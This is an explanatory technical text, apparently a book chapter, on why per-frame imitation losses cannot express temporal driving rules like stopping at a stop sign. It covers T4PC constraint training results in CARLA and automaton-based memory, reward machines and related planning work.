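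### When the policy needs memory

A policy without memory gives the same output (or the same odds of each output, if it chooses at random) whenever it receives the same input. This prevents it from driving correctly only if the same input occurs in two situations that need different outputs. For the stop rule, those situations are before and after the stop.

Whether this happens depends on what the input contains. Suppose the policy receives only its speed and the fact that a sign is near. The car in the stopping trace passes through 2 metres per second once while slowing down and once while pulling away. The policy receives the same input both times, but it should brake the first time and accelerate the second.

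*Chronos* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, states this conflict formally. If two histories end in the same observation and the expert acts differently after each, no function of the current observation can reproduce the expert's behavior. Adding a fixed window of recent observations helps only if the window contains everything the expert's decision depends on.

AutoVLA's camera input covers the last 1.5 seconds. A car that stops 2 metres short of the line and pulls away at 2 metres per second squared reaches the line in 1.4 seconds, so the input still includes the stop. If it stops 10 metres short, it takes 3.2 seconds, and the input no longer includes the stop when the car arrives.

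If the policy also received the car's exact distance from the line, it could separate the two moments in the stopping trace, because the car is 2.5 metres away when it slows through 2 metres per second and 1 metre away when it speeds up through that speed. But Toledo and colleagues note that distances are hard to estimate from a single camera. A policy that has learned to accelerate from 1 metre at 2 metres per second will also accelerate when it arrives there without having stopped, as the rolling car does. The condition has to hold across all the drives the policy may encounter.

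The conflict does not arise if the car stops exactly where the sign's zone ends. The car then moves under the sign only before the stop, so a memoryless policy can brake whenever the car is moving under the sign. Once the car is at rest at the line and the way is clear, the policy can pull away, and by the next frame the sign no longer controls the car's lane.

If such a policy stops too early, it still obeys the stop rule but drives badly. Suppose it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared whenever it is at rest and brakes at the same rate whenever it is moving under the sign, with one-second frames. From a stop 8 metres back, it would reach the line in four moves of 2 metres, stopping after each.

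Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, work out how much memory an imitator needs. They group together situations that have the same observation and the same expert behaviour. The memory needed for the current action is

H(G | O)

which measures, in bits, how uncertain the group G remains once the observation O is known. If the observation always determines the expert's behaviour, this is zero. Now take the observation "sign near, 2 metres per second". If half of the frames with this observation come before the stop and half after it, the policy needs 1 bit. If three-quarters come before it, the average falls to 0.81 bits.

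This formula covers only the current action. A policy may also have to remember a fact it doesn't need yet. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then has to wait. While it waits, its action depends on neither fact, but it needs 2 bits of memory to act correctly later. It needs 1 bit after the grasp and none after the placement. If the robot were shown the slot again before placing the object, it wouldn't need to remember the slot during the wait.

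While a car is at rest at a stop sign, its speed shows that it has stopped. Once the car moves off, its speed no longer shows this, so the policy has to remember the stop until the car passes the line, unless the car stopped right at the line.

The policy doesn't have to remember how long it stopped or where, because neither changes what it should do next. Li and colleagues tested a similar case in which an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses that never affected the expert's choice of action. Their trained policies carried no more than 0.10 bits of memory during the grasp.

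Right-of-way at a junction is harder. If the rule is that the first vehicle to arrive goes first, a policy that stops perfectly at the line may still need to remember the order of arrival.

### Copying a law-abiding driver

Ordinary imitation trains a policy with a per-input loss. If the recorded driver always obeys the stop rule, a policy that copies the driver exactly will obey it too, which may seem to conflict with the proof.

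These points are consistent because an imitation loss is a strict loss of the kind described above. It is zero only when the policy's outputs match the recorded driver's, so it also penalizes other lawful ways of driving. Imitating the driver on each input can therefore teach the stop rule if the policy gets close enough to the driver in the right frames, but the loss doesn't measure whether the policy is close enough to be lawful.

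Suppose the driver is 9 metres from the line at 6 metres per second and brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared, stopping exactly at the line. One policy brakes at 1.9 instead. Its squared error is 0.01 per frame, but it crosses the line at 1.3 metres per second and breaks the rule. Another policy brakes at 2.5 and stops lawfully, 1.8 metres short of the line. Its squared error is 0.25 per frame, so its loss is 25 times higher than that of the policy that broke the rule.

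Missing memory causes a different failure. Suppose the recorded driver is near a sign and moving at 2 metres per second, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared in half of these frames and accelerates at the same rate in the other half. A memoryless policy can't match both. The single output with the lowest average squared error is zero, so the policy coasts at the sign, as the rolling car does in frames 3 and 4. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't change that average. A policy that samples from the driver's range of actions would avoid the average but choose randomly between braking and accelerating.

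Evidence from robotics shows that human demonstrators depend on more than the current input. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) used human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks and could predict a person's action better from the camera views ten steps earlier than from the current ones. If people had responded only to the current view, it should have been at least as informative as an older one. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this dependence as inevitable in human experts, even when they try to avoid it.

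But the dependence that Lazzati and colleagues measured looks more like a reaction delay than a memory of events. On average, a policy that received one delayed observation did at least as well as one that planned several actions at once. A fixed delay wouldn't let a policy obey the stop rule, because the time between stopping and reaching the line varies between drives.

Toledo and colleagues ran the closest test on stop signs. As a baseline for their method, they trained TCP, the camera-based policy that ran a stop sign earlier, for longer with its ordinary loss. After 5, 10 and 15 more passes through the data, its stop-sign infraction score in CARLA was 0.98, 1.02 and 1.06, where lower is better. These differences are well within the variation between runs, so further imitation training produced no visible improvement.

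Toledo and colleagues don't establish that the recorded driver obeyed every stop sign, so the result doesn't show that copying a lawful driver fails. The recordings also contained few examples to learn from. Of 206,268 frames, only 913 showed the car moving within 10 metres of a stop sign that applied to it, and 481 met the conditions for pulling away from one.

### Sorting other traffic rules

The proof also gives a test for other rules. A non-negative per-input loss can be zero on every lawful trace and positive on every violating one if and only if every violating trace contains a frame that occurs in no lawful trace.

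If every violation contains a frame that occurs in no lawful trace, the loss can assign a penalty of 1 to each such frame and zero to all others. But a loss that is zero on all lawful traces must also be zero on any violation whose frames all occur in lawful traces.

An engineer can test a rule by shuffling the frames of a violation and looking for a frame that would be unlawful in any drive. If every violation has such a frame, the rule is about single frames; otherwise, it is temporal. In the four examples below, the frames record lanes, distances, indicators and the policy's output.

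| Rule | Frame from a violation | Could it occur in a lawful drive? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rightmost lane, outside a junction, don't steer right | The policy steers right in that lane | No | Single-frame |
| Don't drive in the opposing lane | The car is in the opposing lane | No | Single-frame |
| Signal before starting a turn | The car is turning with its indicator on | Yes, if it began signalling earlier | Temporal |
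| Don't cut in closely in front of another car | The car is close in front of another | Yes, in a slow queue | Temporal |

Toledo and colleagues use the first rule for training, with the limit set at a steering output of 0.07, or about 5 degrees. As written, the rule passes the test, but a lawful driver might have to exceed the limit on a tight right-hand bend. The test classifies only the rule an engineer has written down, so passing it doesn't mean the rule translates the law well.

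The second rule also passes, but it has the same problem of blame as the Interfuser example. A single-frame rule is easiest to train on when it restricts the output in that frame, as the steering rule does.

For the fourth rule, Ramdhan and colleagues looked for aggressive cut-ins in sequences of scene graphs, which show the other car changing lanes as well as where it ends up.

Some requirements combine both types. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* gives the example of eventually reaching a goal while always avoiding hazards. A per-input loss can enforce the part about hazards, because a robot that steps on one produces a frame that no acceptable trace contains. The part about reaching the goal needs a loss on the whole trace, because a robot that wanders safely and never gets there may produce only frames that would be fine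 in a successful trace.

Whether a loss on single frames can express a rule depends on what each frame records. If each frame included how long the indicator had been on, a turn without enough warning would be visible in a single frame, so the loss could express the signalling rule.

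## Replacing the stop rule with rules about single frames

A loss on single frames can't express the stop rule, but an engineer can write rules that each depend on only one frame and hope that a policy trained on them will stop. Toledo and colleagues tried this with TCP, the camera-based policy that drove past a stop line in the earlier example. They trained it to brake fully while moving near a stop sign and to accelerate once at rest there. These two rules are *frame-level substitutes*, rules about single frames that stand in for a temporal rule.

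TCP then ran 38% fewer stop signs than after the same amount of ordinary training, averaged over three lengths of training. But a car that followed the two rules exactly would drive very badly.

### How T4PC turns a rule into a loss

The method, T4PC (Training for Property Conformance, 2025), accepts rules of the form "if this is true of the input, the output must lie in this range". A program checks the input condition, called the *precondition*, on the frame's scene graph. The *postcondition* gives an interval for each output. In the earlier red-light rule, the precondition is a red or yellow light, and the postcondition is an acceleration output from −1 to −0.25, where any steering value is allowed.

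Before training, the program checks each recorded frame against each rule and stores whether the precondition is true and whether the recorded driver's output meets the postcondition. If too few frames meet a precondition, the program makes more by altering existing frames.

The program also looks for pairs of rules that apply in the same frame but have intervals that don't overlap. No output could obey both rules, so an engineer has to rewrite one of them. This search covers only the recorded frames, so it can miss a conflict that first arises on the road.

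During training, each rule adds a *property loss*. If the precondition is false, the loss is zero. If it is true, the loss is the distance from the output v to the interval [l, u]:

dist(v, [l, u]) = 0 if l ≤ v ≤ u, and otherwise the smaller of |v − l| and |v − u|

Inside the interval, the policy is free to copy the driver. Outside it, the derivative has the same size however large the error is.

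Ordinary imitation can teach a policy to break a rule, because the recorded driver may have broken it. T4PC therefore *masks* the imitation loss, setting it to zero in any frame where the recorded driver's output breaks a rule. The frame is still useful for training, because its image shows a red light and the rule still supplies a penalty.

The total loss for a frame is

L* = Lₘ + Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ

where Lₘ is the masked imitation loss, Lᵢ is the property loss for rule i, and λᵢ is a weight called a *multiplier*. Every multiplier starts at zero. After each pass through the training data, it changes by

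λᵢ ← λᵢ + ρ · (sum of Lᵢ over all frames)

where ρ is a small constant, usually 0.1. This technique, Lagrangian dual optimization, treats each multiplier as a price for breaking a rule, and the price rises for as long as violations continue. Since Lᵢ is never negative, the price never falls.

Suppose the light is red, the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.30 where the driver's was −0.60, and the red-light multiplier has reached 2. The policy's steering matches the driver's, and the imitation loss is the squared error.

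- The driver obeyed the rule, so the imitation loss counts: (0.30 + 0.60)² = 0.81.
- The nearest allowed output is −0.25, so the property loss is 0.55.
- The total is 0.81 + 2 × 0.55 = 1.91.

If the driver had run the light with an output of 0.10, the mask would remove the imitation loss and leave a loss of 1.10. Without the mask, the imitation loss would pull the policy towards 0.10, which is also a violation.

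If the red-light losses add up to 40 over the whole pass, the multiplier rises from 2 to 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 6. On the next pass, the same error of 0.55 adds 6 × 0.55 = 3.30 to the loss.

### Earlier training with logical constraints

T4PC belongs to a line of work on *differentiable logics*, which convert logical formulas into losses. *Property-Driven Training*, part of the documentation for the Vehicle language for specifying neural networks, traces these logics to a 2018 method called semantic loss, which handled formulas in propositional logic. In 2019, DL2 extended the idea to part of first-order logic.

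DL2 gives a true statement a loss of zero and a false one a positive loss. It adds losses for "and", because a sum of nonnegative numbers is zero only if all of them are. It multiplies them for "or", because a product is zero if either factor is. For example, "steer left to at least −0.5 or right to at least 0.5" becomes

max(0, s + 0.5) × max(0, 0.5 − s)

where s is the steering output. At s = 0.2 the loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and at s = 0.6 it is zero. T4PC can't express this rule, because its allowed outputs must form a single block.

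*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general method. It also trains on rules of the form "if P is true of the input, then Q is true of the output", and an engineer can choose which differentiable logic converts Q into a loss. At each step, the program searches the inputs that satisfy P for one whose output badly breaks Q, and training reduces the loss on that input. The policy therefore learns from inputs that may not be in the recordings.

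In exchange, the precondition P must be a set of fixed limits on the input numbers. This suits the drone controller that Flinkow and colleagues tested, since its inputs have physical meanings. But no practical set of limits on pixel values describes "a stop sign controls the car's lane". T4PC avoids this by reading the precondition from a scene graph, but it can then penalize violations only on the frames it has.

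Neither approach handles the order of events. Flinkow and colleagues' framework offers signal temporal logic as an option, but they apply it to a single output, so its temporal operators have no sequence to evaluate.

### Results on recorded frames

Toledo and colleagues first tested T4PC on six rules that don't involve stop signs. They trained the simple one-image policy described earlier on frames from five simulated towns in CARLA and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six towns had been the test town.

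The paper gives the size of the dataset as 400,487 frames, which is the number used when the experiment holds out Town 01. The counts for the separate towns add up to 473,883.

The table shows the total violations across the six test towns. "Brake" means an acceleration output of −0.25 or lower, and "accelerate" means 0.25 or higher.

| Rule | Ordinary training | T4PC, this rule alone | T4PC, all six rules |
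|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if something is within 10 m ahead in the lane | 522 | 192 | 423 |
| Brake at a red or yellow light | 4,198 | 854 | 1,118 |
| Accelerate if the lane is clear for 25 m, with no red or yellow light and no stop sign | 2,293 | 1,511 | 1,781 |
| Accelerate at a green light if the lane is clear for 10 m | 588 | 190 | 471 |
| Don't steer right in the rightmost lane, outside a junction | 5,912 | 0 | 0 |
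| Don't steer left in the leftmost lane, outside a junction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With all six rules, the total falls by 72%, from 13,513 to 3,793. Much of that comes from the rule against steering right, which the policy learned perfectly. Without that rule, the reduction is 50%.

Rules that depend on distance did worse when trained together. The rule about obstacles within 10 metres lost most of its gain, and in two towns it had more violations than with ordinary training, at 70 compared with 38 in Town 04 and 227 compared with 133 in Town 07. Toledo and colleagues attribute the weaker results to competition between rules that push the policy to brake and rules that push it to accelerate. The stop-sign substitutes depend on a distance and require opposite outputs, so both problems apply to them.

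Most of the extra computing time comes from adding the first rule. The median time for a batch of 256 images rose from 232 milliseconds to 612 with one rule and 618 with six. Fifteen passes through the data took about 78 minutes with ordinary training and 209 with six rules, not counting roughly 100 minutes to load the images.

Longer training gave diminishing returns. In a separate run with all six rules, violations on validation frames fell from 10,099 to 742 after 15 passes and reached their lowest count, 364, after 63 passes. The 63 passes took 21 hours, compared with five hours for the first 15.

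T4PC can also adjust a policy that has already been trained, and Toledo and colleagues later used it this way on TCP. When they trained on one rule at a time, violations fell by about as much as with training from scratch, but accuracy fell more. After training on the green-light rule, the policy's acceleration error was 15% higher than after further ordinary training.

All of these tests used recorded frames, not rollouts.

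### The two substitutes for the stop rule

For TCP, Toledo and colleagues wrote two rules based on section 46.2-821, the source of the stop rule:

- **Brake rule:** if the car is moving at 0.1 metres per second or more and a stop sign within 10 metres applies to it, the acceleration output must be −1 or lower.
- **Go rule:** if the car is slower than that, a stop sign within 10 metres applies to it and nothing is within 7 metres ahead in its lane, the acceleration output must be 0.75 or higher.

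TCP's acceleration output ranges from −1 to 0.75. Within that range, the brake rule allows only −1, the hardest braking, and the go rule allows only 0.75, the strongest acceleration.

The policy can still copy how hard the driver brakes under the red-light rule, as long as it brakes enough. Under the stop-sign rules, the mask discards any driver output other than the required value, and the property loss pulls the policy towards that value, which in effect relabels the frame. A driver who slows gently to a halt at the line violates the brake rule in every frame of the last 10 metres, so the policy doesn't learn from that driver's braking there.

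Only 0.44% of the recorded frames met the brake rule's precondition, and 0.23% met the go rule's. Toledo and colleagues therefore took the frames that met all of a rule's conditions except possibly the one on speed, and changed the speed given to the policy. They made 19 new frames from each image for the brake rule and 10 from each image for the go rule, which raised the shares to 10.75% and 5.62%.

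The new frames for each rule came from fewer than 1,500 images. The two sets of images must overlap heavily, because the preconditions differ only in speed and in whether the lane ahead is clear. The policy therefore often received the same image with two different speeds and had to produce opposite outputs.

### How TCP drove after training

Toledo and colleagues started from the published version of TCP and trained it for 5, 10 or 15 more passes, with and without T4PC. For each length and method, they trained five networks and ran each one five times on each of ten routes in CARLA, for 250 drives. The infraction columns in the table are averages per drive.

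| Extra passes | Training | Stop signs run | Vehicle collisions | Times blocked | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 79.20 |
| 5 | T4PC | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 81.09 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 1.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 78.37 |
| 10 | T4PC | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 81.98 |
| 15 | Ordinary | 1.06 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 75.99 |
| 15 | T4PC | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 81.81 |

T4PC reduced stop-sign violations by 45% after 5 passes, 42% after 10 and 28% after 15. The best version still ran about one stop sign in every two drives.

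After 5 passes, the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. The 250 drives aren't independent, because they come from only five networks. But even if all the variation between runs came from differences between networks, the drop of 0.44 would be more than three times its standard error. After 15 passes, the drop is a little over two standard errors by the same calculation, which is weaker evidence.

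Individual networks can do much worse than the average. For a later experiment, Toledo picked one T4PC network and one ordinary network at random. Over 50 drives each, the T4PC network averaged 0.94 stop-sign violations and the ordinary network averaged 1.10, a difference of only 15%.

The policy also got stuck more often. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* counts a car as blocked if it takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, and the simulator then ends the route. After 5 passes with T4PC, the car was blocked in about 9% of drives, compared with none with ordinary training.

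That probably explains why the driving score rose so little after 5 passes. The score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for infractions. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies the score by 0.80 for each stop sign run. If Toledo and colleagues' tests used the same factor, the drop from 0.98 violations to 0.54 should have added about 8 points, but the score rose by less than 2. Blocked drives that lost about 70 points each would account for the difference. After 15 passes, when few drives were blocked, the expected gain was 5.5 points and the actual gain was 5.8.

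*T4PC* reports significant gains in driving score after both 10 and 15 passes. Toledo's dissertation analyses the drives individually and finds a significant gain only after 15.

*GraphPilot* (2025) also shows the risk of judging a policy by its infractions alone. It gives scene graphs to language-based driving models during training but has no loss term that penalizes broken rules. One version had the best infraction score, 0.88, but completed an average of only 48% of each route, so it had fewer chances to commit infractions.

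### Results for a second driving system

Toledo and colleagues also applied T4PC to Interfuser, which combines a neural network with a hand-written controller. The network plans waypoints and reports traffic lights and stop signs, and the controller uses this information to set steering and acceleration. Interfuser ran no stop signs in any of the tests, with or without T4PC, so its results provide no evidence about how well the two substitutes work.

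They trained it instead on the four acceleration rules from the first experiment. Backpropagation can't pass through the controller's code, so they trained another network to imitate the controller's acceleration output and used that network in its place during training. They had to reduce ρ to 0.001 because larger values disrupted the imitation loss.

After three passes there was little change. After seven, red-light violations fell from 0.42 to 0.19 per drive and pedestrian collisions from 0.28 to 0.17, but route timeouts rose from 0.14 to 0.23. Although one of the four rules requires braking for anything close ahead, average vehicle collisions were slightly higher with T4PC at every length of training. These increases were not significant, nor were any of the changes in driving score.

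Both systems are old for this field. They ranked among the top three on CARLA's leaderboard in June 2022. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) introduced TransFuser++, which beat Interfuser by a large margin on a benchmark of long routes. A later version came second in a 2024 CARLA competition, according to *History of the TransFuser Family*.

T4PC's gains may not carry over to stronger policies, but the problem remains. The newer models that Luo and colleagues tested in 2026 rarely planned to stop at stop signs before they received special training.

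### Obeying the two rules to the letter

The behaviour of a perfectly obedient car shows what the two rules require. This example assumes that the sign stands at the line and the policy produces 20 outputs a second. It also assumes that full braking slows the car at 8 metres per second squared and that the car accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared.

Nothing in the rules makes the car slow down until it is 10 metres from the sign. A car that brakes steadily from speed v takes v/a seconds to stop, where a is the deceleration, and its average speed is v/2. It therefore covers a distance of d = v²/2a, so stopping within d requires

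a = v²/2d

Stopping within 10 metres from a speed of 10 metres per second takes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking but possible. From 15 metres per second, it takes 11.25 metres per second squared, which is more than the brakes can deliver. The car can stop within 10 metres from at most 12.6 metres per second, or about 45 kilometres per hour. On a faster road, the policy would have to learn from the recorded driver to slow down earlier.

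A slower car has the opposite problem. At 6 metres per second, full braking stops it after 2.25 metres, with 7.75 metres still to go. The go rule now requires full acceleration. One frame later, the car has moved 2.5 millimetres and reached 0.1 metres per second, which counts as moving, so the brake rule applies again. If the car takes the whole next frame to stop, it moves another 2.5 millimetres.

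It would therefore creep forward 5 millimetres every tenth of a second and take about two and a half minutes to reach the line. If it braked harder during each cycle, it would creep even more slowly. The automaton would accept this drive, because the car has stopped before passing the sign.

The go rule also leaves out the duty to yield. It checks only the car's own lane for obstacles, so it requires full acceleration even when a lorry is crossing from the side. This had no clear effect in the test drives, where vehicle collisions were slightly more common with T4PC after 5 and 10 passes but less common after 15.

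The brake rule's total penalty is a poor measure of whether a drive was lawful, because it can be more than twice as high for a driver who stops as for one who doesn't. Suppose the braking output is proportional to deceleration, so that −0.25 means 2 metres per second squared. A driver who enters the zone at 6.3 metres per second and brakes at that rate stops at the line after about 63 frames, each with a penalty of 0.75, for a total of about 47. A driver who coasts past the sign at 10 metres per second spends only 20 frames in the zone, each with a penalty of 1, for a total of 20.

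The loss in the previous section that requires braking of v²/2d would avoid the early stop, because it adjusts braking to speed and distance. T4PC's intervals are fixed, but an engineer could approximate that loss with a separate rule for each band of speed and distance. The policy would then have to judge distance more precisely from its camera.

### Why the training helped anyway

TCP ran fewer stop signs after T4PC, but the results don't show which part of the method was responsible. T4PC changed the loss and gave the policy far more frames near stop signs. Toledo and colleagues say that T4PC used these extra frames but don't mention giving them to the ordinary networks, so the networks they compared may have differed in both loss and training data.

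A fairer test would give both versions the extra frames. For these two rules, ordinary imitation could use the required outputs as labels, −1 for moving frames and 0.75 for stopped ones. If imitation with these labels did as well as T4PC, the benefit would come from the relabelled examples, and the multipliers would add little.

The extra frames may have helped by training the policy to use its speed. The same image often appeared both when the car was moving and had to brake and when it was stopped and had to accelerate, so the policy could reduce its loss only by using its speed input.

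It is also unclear why most cars didn't get stuck creeping. One possible reason is that a network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so the policy may not switch sharply from accelerating to braking at 0.1 metres per second. A car that kept accelerating a little longer could build up enough speed to get away. Another is that the sign leaves the front camera's view as the car gets close. The simulator's scene graph still records the sign, but without it in the image, the policy may stop braking and go back to copying the driver. Data on speeds near the signs would help test both explanations, but Toledo and colleagues don't report any.

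The trend with longer training is also hard to explain. Between 5 and 15 passes, stop-sign violations rose from 0.54 to 0.76 per drive while blocked drives fell from 9% to 2%. Both changes would make sense if the policy were returning to the recorded driver's habits, stopping less often and getting stuck less often. But the multipliers can't fall during training, so the penalties for breaking the rules never weakened.

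Toledo also used the same two rules to correct TCP's outputs during driving, which reduced violations further without retraining. TCP receives one image, the car's speed and the next point on the route. Neither use of the rules adds a record of whether the car has already stopped, so the brake rule still requires full braking when the car pulls away after a lawful stop.

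## Giving the policy a memory of whether it has stopped

The automaton already records whether the car has stopped, which those two rules do not. It is in S3 while the car still has to stop, and in S1 after the car has stopped at a sign but before it passes the sign. If the policy receives this state along with each image, it needs only a single frame to determine whether the car should brake or go.

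At each frame, a program updates the automaton with the values of hasStop and isStopped and then gives the new state to the policy. The program can do this before the policy chooses its output because both propositions depend only on the policy's input.

### The product construction

Let s be the state of the world, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles, and let q be the automaton state. The *product* of the world and the automaton has the pair (s, q) as its state. If L(s) lists the propositions that are true in s, and δ is the automaton's transition table, then the probability of moving to the pair (s′, q′) after action a is

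P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The car moves as before, and the table determines q′. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) note in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* that a policy on the product needs no further memory. If some policy has the best possible chance of satisfying the formula, a policy that looks only at the current pair has the same chance. This assumes that the policy knows s, but a camera shows only part of s.

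The earlier proof about per-input losses treated the rolling trace as the start of one lawful drive joined to the end of another. When each frame includes the automaton state, the frames after the join no longer match those in the second drive.

| Frames of the rolling trace | Lawful drive with the same frames | State in the lawful drive | State in the rolling trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The car that goes on to stop at the line | S2, S3, S3, S3 | S2, S3, S3, S3 |
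| 5 | The stopping trace | S1 | S3 |
| 6 | The stopping trace | S2 | S4 |

A per-input loss can now be zero on every lawful trace and positive on every violation, for example by adding 1 for each frame in S4. The two nine-frame drives can also be told apart, because the driver who stops at both signs moves for two frames in S3 and two in S1, while the driver who ignores the second sign moves for three in S3 and one in S1.

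A penalty in S4 still comes too late to correct the driving, but a penalty at frame 5 is early enough. The rolling car still has to stop at that point, but it is 1 metre from the line, moving at 2 metres per second, and accelerating. It will cross the line within a second without stopping, so no lawful drive contains that combination of state and output.

### Two rules that use the automaton state

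An engineer can now write one rule for each side of the stop:

- **Stop owed (S3):** brake at v²/2d or harder, where v is the speed and d is the distance to the line.
- **Stop made (S1, with the sign still controlling the lane) and road clear:** accelerate at some minimum rate g or faster.

The first rule keeps the earlier braking penalty, max(0, a + v²/2d), where a is the acceleration the policy chooses. The second rule's penalty is max(0, g − a).

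Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second, 20 metres from the line, and the sign already controls its lane. The first rule requires braking of 8²/(2 × 20) = 1.6 metres per second squared, which would stop the car at the line in five seconds. If the policy brakes at only 1.0, the penalty is 0.6, and backpropagation can use that error straight away. If the car instead coasts for a second, it is 12 metres from the line and must brake at 2.67. After two seconds of coasting, it is 4 metres away and must brake at 8, the most that the earlier examples allow.

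Without the automaton state, the same braking formula gave the stopping car a loss of 4 for pulling away after its lawful stop. The new rule doesn't apply in S1, so that loss falls to zero, while the rolling car's loss stays at 5.07. A car that stops 7.75 metres short can now pull away at 2 metres per second squared and reach the line in under three seconds, instead of creeping for two and a half minutes as it did under the two substitutes.

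The rules still depend on a good estimate of distance. If a policy always overestimates the distance to the line by half a metre, it will brake smoothly but stop half a metre too far forward.

### Actions that keep compliance possible

The braking rule is stricter than the stop rule, since a driver who coasts for a second and then brakes harder still stops lawfully. A more general approach allows any action after which the car can still comply. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, define the allowed actions in state s as

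Act(s) = { a : Prᵐᵃˣ(s, a ⊨ φ) > λ }

Here Prᵐᵃˣ is the probability of satisfying the formula φ if the car takes action a now and the best possible actions from then on. The engineer chooses the threshold λ, for example 0.99.

Bouton and colleagues let their car choose an acceleration of −4, −2, 0 or +2 metres per second squared. The next table applies each of these to the rolling trace, assuming that each action lasts one second and its outcome is certain. The state is S3 in all four frames.

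| Frame | Distance and speed | Braking rule allows | Compliance stays possible after | Rolling car chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 m, 6 m/s | −4, −2 | −4, −2 | −4 |
| 3 | 5 m, 2 m/s | −4, −2 | −4, −2, 0, +2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 m, 2 m/s | −4, −2 | −4, −2, 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 m, 2 m/s | −4, −2 | −4, −2 | +2 |

This identifies the choice in frame 5 as the one that makes the rolling car's violation unavoidable. The braking rule also penalizes frames 3 and 4, after which the car could still avoid a violation.

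The threshold matters when outcomes are uncertain. In frame 3, accelerating at +2 would leave the car 2 metres from the line at 4 metres per second, where only full braking can stop it in time. If a wet road makes full braking fall short one time in twenty, the chance of complying after +2 is 0.95, so a threshold of 0.99 rules out +2. Coasting is still allowed, because gentle braking would be enough a second later.

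To find these probabilities, a program works backwards from later situations to earlier ones:

Prᵐᵃˣ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ Prᵐᵃˣ(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For the stop rule, s has to include the automaton state, and the probability is zero in S4. If no action passes the threshold, Bouton and colleagues have the car take the one with the best chance of complying. A car that enters a 10-metre zone at 15 metres per second is in that position, and should brake as hard as it can.

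Bouton and colleagues tested the method on a simulated left turn across the path of a car and a pedestrian, with a formula that ruled out collisions. The trained policy was more efficient than a rule-based driver. But the method needs a model of how every road user moves, and it requires dividing positions and speeds into a grid. They left large state spaces and problems without a model to future work.

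The braking rule needs no such model, and it gives the policy a definite error to correct in every frame. It also leads to smoother driving. The general approach would let a car coast at 8 metres per second until it was 4 metres from the line and then brake as hard as possible, so it would need a separate penalty for discomfort. It would also let the car wait at the line forever, because the stop rule allows that. The second hand-written rule is meant to make the car move off.

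### Rewards that depend on history

Adding memory so that a reward depends only on the present is an old idea in planning. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. This reward depends on the past, so the standard methods for computing a best policy don't apply. Bacchus et al. wrote such rewards in a temporal logic that refers to the past, and gave an algorithm that labels each state with the past facts needed to determine the reward. A best policy for the labelled states is also a best policy for the original problem.

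The number of labels depends on what past information the reward requires. Tracking whether something has ever happened takes two labels. Tracking whether it happened exactly n steps ago can take 2ⁿ, because the program has to store a yes or no for each of the last n steps. At 20 frames per second, a rule about whether the car was at rest exactly five seconds ago would need 2¹⁰⁰ labels. The stop rule needs only four states because it depends on the order of events, not their exact timing.

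*LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) replaced the labels with automata compiled from formulas on finite traces, and proved that the product gives the same rewards as the original problem. In the basic version, the agent earns a reward at every step where the trace so far satisfies the formula. If that reward is 1, the stopping trace earns 6 and the rolling trace earns 5, but a car that stays parked for 100 frames earns 100. The paper also describes a version that rewards only the complete trace, which would give the parked car and the stopping car 1 each and the rolling car nothing.

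A *reward machine* is an automaton that supplies a different reward function in each of its states. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the idea in detail. The two rules above have this form, with one penalty in S3 and another in S1. A reward machine can express any reward that depends on the past only through a finite number of automaton states, which excludes rewards that depend on an unlimited count, such as the number of signs the car has passed since leaving the factory.

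These constructions are consistent with the limits that Abel and colleagues proved for Markov rewards. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others.

According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, a Markov reward can express a task defined as a set of best policies if and only if the set contains exactly the policies that choose from a list of allowed actions in each state. On the grid, each square's list would have to include all four directions, which would also allow an agent to go up from one square and left from the next.

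The stop rule fails in the same way for a car that knows only its speed and that a sign is near. At 2 metres per second, the list of allowed actions must include both braking and accelerating, because the car doesn't know whether it has already stopped. A policy that always accelerates is then as good as any other. With the automaton state, S3 and S1 have separate lists, each containing the actions that keep compliance possible.

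This doesn't contradict Abel and colleagues. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear, their limits concern rewards that are Markov in the task's own state space, and the product changes that space. One of their counterexamples would hold however much memory were added, because it requires a reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, but two such driving policies would behave identically on the road.

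### Past frames and recurrent networks

An engineer could instead give the policy its recent images and let it infer whether the car has stopped. As with AutoVLA, a fixed window of images fails if the stop happened before the window begins.

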